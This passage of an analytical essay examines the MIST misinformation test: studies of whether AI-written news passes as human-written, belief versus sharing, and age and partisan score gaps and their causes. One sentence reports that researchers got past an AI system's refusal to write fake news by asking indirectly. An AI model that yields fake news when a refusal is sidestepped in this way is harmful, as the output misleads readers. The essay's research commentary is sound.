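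Two studies from 2026 separate the questions that the MIST combines. In *Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), participants rated each news text on two scales, one from fake to legitimate and the other from human-written to machine-written. The study found no significant difference between human and AI texts on either scale, based on 918 evaluations from 154 people. GPT-4 seemed the most human, with an average of 0.20 on a scale where lower means more human, and the next model scored 0.44.

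The sample was too small for firm conclusions about particular models. The researchers had 2,301 texts in four languages, so well over half of them cannot have been evaluated. GPT-4o, a newer model than GPT-4, scored 0.47, which may reflect noise in the data more than the quality of its writing. A real difference could also fail to reach statistical significance in a sample of this size.

The same team then analysed a larger sample of 2,318 judgments, made by 1,054 people, of texts from six language models (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026, *Can Humans Tell?*). Again, participants could not reliably tell machine-written text from human text, even when the model had only 7 billion parameters. The team also reports that accuracy fell after about 30 texts in a row, but participants judged only about two on average, so that finding must rest on a small minority of them.

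Both studies support the view that AI-written news can pass for human writing. This is a step toward showing that AI-written fakes are as believable as human-written ones, but it doesn't establish that, because a reader who can't tell who wrote a story can still see that it is false. The first study's comparison of legitimacy ratings comes closer to measuring believability, but it groups texts by author and not by whether they are true.

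The models in the first study date from 2023 and 2024, so even this recent work is limited evidence about the best models of late 2026. Fake news from those newer models is probably at least as convincing, when they don't refuse to write it. Refusals matter more than they did with GPT-2, which continued any text it was given. The system used in the South African study rejected direct requests for fake news, so the researchers had to ask indirectly.

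### From a believable headline to a changed mind

The MIST and the YouGov poll recorded each person's verdict on a headline once and didn't check what the person believed before or afterwards. Someone who called the vaccine headline real may have distrusted vaccines for years. The 42% therefore can't show that GPT-2's headline changed anyone's mind.

Kreps and colleagues tested whether reading the AI-generated stories changed people's views on foreign policy. They found little effect, even though many readers found the stories credible. A single story about North Korea is a modest test, since most Americans already had a poor opinion of the country. AI text can still persuade, as Bashardoust and colleagues mention research in which AI-written propaganda was more persuasive than human propaganda.

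People can also share fake news without believing it. In the GPT-4 experiment, the correlation between how accurate a claim seemed and whether a person would share it was only 0.16. This may be why participants were as willing to share the AI-written claims as the human-written ones, even though they believed the AI-written ones less. A test of belief such as the MIST would not detect this kind of sharing.

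As for van der Linden's election forecast, Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* reports that manipulated and wholly AI-generated content appeared but that its effect on the information environment fell short of initial expectations. This is a broad judgement, not a measurement of what voters believed. The people who made such content may not have been trying to change minds. In its article on GPT-2, Brookings notes that Russia's Internet Research Agency, which spread misinformation during the 2016 American election, was trying to entrench people's existing attitudes. An experiment that measures only changes of opinion could easily miss entrenchment.

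## Which groups score lower, and what the gaps mean

Younger people and conservatives score lower on average in the two large datasets that compare groups on the MIST. One is the YouGov poll of April 2023. The other comes from volunteers who took the test on a public website, and was published in 2025 in *Profiling misinformation susceptibility*, by Yara Kyrychenko, Hyunjin Koo, Götz and others. YouGov described its lower-scoring groups as more likely to be fooled by misinformation, and Neuroscience News' *Who Falls for Fake News?* described those in the online study as more likely to believe it. A lower total doesn't establish either claim, because people also lose points for calling real news fake.

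### The poll and the online study

YouGov selected respondents from people who had signed up for its surveys so that they matched the adult population, then weighted the answers by characteristics such as age, education and past vote. Americans under 45 averaged 12 out of 20, below the overall average of 13, and those aged 45 or over averaged 15. Among under-45s, 37% scored 10 or less, compared with 14% of older people. At the top of the scale, 15% of under-45s scored 17 or more, compared with 35% of older people. A third of Democrats scored 17 or more, compared with 28% of independents and 14% of Republicans.

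Among people who spent two hours or less a day online for recreation, 30% scored 17 or more, compared with 15% of those who spent nine hours or more. YouGov offers this as a possible reason for the age gap, since younger people spend more time online, but it is unlikely to be the whole reason. Even if every younger person were a heavy user and every older person a light one, these figures would imply a 15-point gap in the share of high scorers, and the actual gap was 20 points. Internet use may still matter in its own right. Snijders, Simpson-Kent and Roozenbeek conclude that protecting young adults from misinformation may require changing their digital behaviour as well as improving their education and reasoning.

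The online study ran from June 2023 to July 2024. *Gen Z and conservatives show higher misinformation susceptibility, large-scale study finds* (Dolan, 2025) reports that people heard about the website through press releases, social media, universities and word of mouth, and that more than 114,000 submissions came with permission to use the data. The researchers analysed responses from 66,242 people who took the MIST-20, from the 24 countries with at least 250 submissions each. Their model allowed for differences between countries and for the other characteristics they had recorded.

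Generation Z, born between 1997 and 2012, scored lowest. Scores rose with education and generally fell along the political scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative. Women and non-binary people scored lower than men, though the difference for women was slight. These patterns generally held for both Americans and non-Americans.

The volunteers also rated their own ability to spot fake news on a five-point scale. People who rated themselves higher tended to score higher. This link was stronger for women than for men, and stronger for Generation Z than for older generations, but weak for extreme conservatives. A strong link shows only that the confident members of a group did better than the unconfident ones. It can't show whether the group judged its ability accurately, because the link would be just as strong if everyone in the group rated themselves one point too high. The link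 therefore doesn't support the interpretation in a University of British Columbia release, carried by Neuroscience News, that Generation Z had predicted its own poor performance and that people with more education had overestimated themselves.

### Open-mindedness and bias

In the 2023 article, the trait most closely related to MIST scores is actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to seek out and consider evidence against one's own opinions. Maertens and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 in the American norm sample, so the trait accounts for about a quarter of the variation in scores. The correlation with the habit of reflecting before answering was 0.29.

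In the smaller sample of 510 Americans, people who trusted scientists and doctors more had higher scores (a correlation of 0.36 for each), while people with more narcissistic or psychopathic traits had lower ones (−0.26 and −0.30). The researchers had expected openness to experience to matter, but its correlation with scores was 0.02. People who trusted the government more scored slightly lower (−0.11). This is odd because four of the test's false headlines are about government misconduct, and people who trust the government might be expected to doubt them.

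Questionnaires on open-mindedness ask people how far they agree with statements such as "People should always take into consideration evidence that goes against their opinions." It is easier to agree with such statements than to act on them. Even so, open-mindedness (0.43) again predicted MIST scores better than conservatism (−0.34), skill with numbers (0.25) or reflection (0.15) in *Susceptibility to misinformation is consistent across question framings and response modes*. Roozenbeek and his co-authors treat a lack of open-mindedness as a sign of myside bias, the tendency to accept claims that suit one's own side and reject claims that don't. They conclude that myside bias and partisanship explain susceptibility better than analytical thinking does.

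Hubeny and colleagues measured myside bias directly, and their results cast doubt on that reading. They had 274 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans, judge 80 political headlines. Half of the headlines were true and half false, and within each half equal numbers favoured each party. They then had 222 people, mostly British, judge true and false statements about COVID-19 vaccines, balanced in the same way between pro-vaccine and anti-vaccine claims. For each person they calculated

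truth sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

acceptance threshold = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where H is the share of true statements that the person called true and F is the share of false statements that the person called true. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. A high threshold means a reluctance to call anything true. Myside bias is the amount by which a person's threshold is higher for unwelcome claims than for welcome ones.

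All three measures helped predict who would believe false statements. To avoid circularity, the researchers calculated the measures from half the statements and predicted answers to the other half. Open-minded people had higher truth sensitivity on both topics (0.28 for politics and 0.37 for vaccines), but they were not reliably less biased toward their own side (0.13 and −0.12). They probably do well on the MIST mainly because they are better at telling true from false, and less because they are free of partisanship. None of the 15 traits in the study reliably predicted either the acceptance threshold or myside bias.

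### Younger people and old headlines

In the YouGov poll, people under 45 correctly identified an average of 6 real headlines and 6 of the 10 false ones. Older people identified 8 real headlines and 7 false ones. Two-thirds of the age gap therefore comes from younger people calling more real headlines fake. The other third comes from younger people believing four false headlines on average, compared with three for older people.

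Outside a test, where most news is real, the imbalance would be greater. If 5 of every 100 headlines were false and people judged them as they did in the poll, the average younger person would wrongly reject 38 real headlines and accept 2 false ones. The average older person would wrongly reject 19 and accept 1.5.

YouGov suggests that younger adults may trust headlines less in general. The formulas from Hubeny and colleagues give a rough check of this, though YouGov rounded its averages to whole headlines.

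| Age group | H | F | Truth sensitivity | Acceptance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| 45 and over | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.37 | −0.16 |

Younger people were a little more reluctant than older people to call headlines real, but the two groups differed much more in truth sensitivity. Younger people missed 4 of the 10 real headlines and caught 6 of the false ones. If they had been as good as older people at telling real from false, and had missed those 4 only because they were more suspicious, they should have caught almost 9 false headlines.

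Careless answers could also lower both scores, since random clicking gives about 5 out of 10 on each. YouGov found no significant age difference in skipped questions, but that check doesn't detect random clicking. Still, random clicking seems very unlikely to explain the whole gap, because at least half of the under-45s would have had to do it if the rest scored as well as older respondents.

The age of the headlines is a more serious problem. The real ones date from about 2018 and 2019, when the youngest people in the poll were 13 or 14. Among older respondents, 88% recognised the headline about Republicans' divided views of Trump's conduct as real, compared with 70% of younger ones. The figures were 72% and 55% for the Hyatt headline, but 62% and 59% for the survey result on attitudes toward the EU, which few people of any age would remember. This pattern is consistent with older people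 partly relying on memory. The EU gap could also be smaller because that headline is the hardest real one in the test, and groups tend to differ less when most people are guessing.

Nobody had seen the false headlines before, so memory of old news can't easily explain the results for them. Among younger people, 42% believed the headline about oil companies and the military-industrial complex controlling the media, compared with 20% of older people.

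Maertens and colleagues address the worry that the headlines are ageing with data from 547 Americans who took the test in August 2022. Their statistical model fit these answers about as well as those from September 2020 (0.92 against 0.90 on an index where 1 is best). This is good evidence that the headlines still work together as a test, but weak evidence that they are fair to every age group, because the model could fit just as well if most younger people had lost a point or two on stories from their schooldays. The test's correlation with DEPICT, an older test of deceptive headlines, was also higher in 2022 than in April 2020 (0.64 against 0.50), but the 2020 sample was paid volunteers and the 2022 sample was a national quota sample.

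The weak correlation between news consumption and MIST scores (0.22), which the paper also cites, doesn't settle the question of age either. People who follow the news closely today may not have done so in 2018, so asking about general news consumption could miss older people's advantage.

The age gap also appears outside the MIST. In *Susceptibility to Online Misinformation*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024) pooled 31 experiments with 11,561 participants and found that older people were better at telling true news from false.

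Yet older Americans shared more false articles on Facebook around the 2016 election, according to research by Guess, Nagler and Tucker cited in *BELIEFSIM* (Borah, Khan and colleagues, 2026). Both findings can be right, because people share stories for reasons other than belief, and older users may have come across more false stories. Everyone who takes the MIST sees the same ten false headlines, so the test can't show who encounters the most misinformation or who passes it on. Joshi (2026) goes further, arguing in *Understanding Misinformation Susceptibility in Generation Z Adults* that susceptibility comes from the interaction between people and their online surroundings and is not a stable trait.

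### Conservatives and the slant of the headlines

Two of the ten false headlines in the MIST-20 disparage the left, and none disparages the right. The imbalance is larger in the MIST-16, where two of the eight false headlines accuse left-wingers of lying and another calls climate scientists' work unreliable. Because of this imbalance, conservatives would score lower than liberals even if both groups were equally skilled and equally biased toward their own side.

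The table shows how many supporters of each party called eight of the headlines real in the YouGov poll.

| Headline (shortened) | Correct answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wingers more likely to lie for a higher salary | Fake | under 40% | 56% |
| Left-wing extremism does more damage than terrorism | Fake | under 40% | 54% |
| Government manipulates public's view of genetic engineering | Fake | 36% | 60% |
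| Officials manipulated stock prices to hide scandals | Fake | 40% | 53% |
| America is less respected globally | Real | 67% | 82% |
| Republicans divided in views of Trump's conduct | Real | 78% | 83% |
| Democrats more supportive of federal science spending | Real | 80% | 68% |
| Attitudes toward EU are largely positive | Real | 70% | 54% |

The average Republican falls at least 0.3 points behind the average Democrat on the two headlines about the left, and another 0.37 on the two about the government, which mention neither party. On the four real headlines, the differences almost cancel out, and Democrats average 2.95 correct answers to Republicans' 2.87. The headlines' slant therefore explains only part of the party gap.

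Headlines about the government may not be politically neutral either, because their slant can depend on who is president when people read them. Joe Biden was president when YouGov ran the poll, so Republicans may have been more willing than usual to believe bad things about federal officials. The headline about America being less respected dates from 2018, when Donald Trump was president, but respondents saw no dates. YouGov suggests that Republicans did better on it because it seemed to reflect badly on Biden.

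The developers found no headline that favoured liberals or conservatives of equal ability, but their sample was small. Their check also estimated ability from the headlines themselves, so it could miss a slant that many of them share. Roozenbeek and his co-authors checked for slant more directly in their sample of 2,622 Americans. They removed the three false headlines that leaned furthest to the right, and their conclusions stayed the same, including that conservatives scored lower.

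Evidence from other countries also suggests that the gap isn't just due to two headlines. Conservatives scored lower in the online study even without the American participants. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a function of motivated reasoning and news topic* (Bertolotti, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a representative sample of 3,025 Italians, people with right-wing, populist or conspiracist views were worse at telling real news from fake, and that performance varied with the topic. The size of the gap may therefore depend on which false stories researchers choose. Researchers could separate myside bias from skill by using equal numbers of false headlines against each side, as the political study by Hubeny and colleagues did, but the MIST would need new headlines for this.

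The Foundation for Freedom Online, an advocacy group, objects that the test makes young people and conservatives look susceptible when they simply rely less on mainstream media. People who got news from the Associated Press had the highest average in the YouGov poll, at 16 out of 20. But only one of the headlines came from the Associated Press, so remembering its stories could have added at most one point. These readers may have been better informed in other ways, or already more careful readers.

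### Who takes the test

Volunteers for an online quiz are not a cross-section of the public. Young conservatives who seek out a university's misinformation test are probably unlike most young conservatives, and older liberals who do so may represent their own group better or worse than that. The gaps in the online study could therefore be too large or too small. Adjusting for education and politics doesn't solve this, because the volunteers may also differ from other people in their interest in the subject.

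The test was available only in English. Dolan reports that volunteers in Belgium, Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden did about as well as Americans, although many of the headlines are about American news. The most likely explanation is that people in those countries who take a news quiz in English are unusually well educated or unusually interested in the news.

Maertens and colleagues warn that where researchers recruit people seems to matter more than whether they are American or British, even with quota samples. They were comparing how well the statistical model fits the answers, but average scores show the same pattern. The American and British norm samples averaged only a point apart, while the Americans whom Roozenbeek and his co-authors recruited through Prolific averaged about two points above the American norm when given the same two answer options. The Prolific participants were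 also younger, averaging 37 years old against 45 in the American norm sample, so a different way of recruiting people can more than offset the age gap in scores.

With tens of thousands of participants, even very small differences become statistically significant. If scores in the online study varied as much as in the original MIST sample, a gap of a tenth of a headline between two groups of 10,000 would be significant. ScienceAlert notes that the differences between groups "weren't huge". According to Dolan, the researchers reply that small differences can have real consequences because people see so much information online. Such differences may matter across whole populations, but age doesn't predict an individual's score well. In the YouGov poll, about one in seven people under 45 scored 17 or more, and about one in seven older people scored 10 or less.
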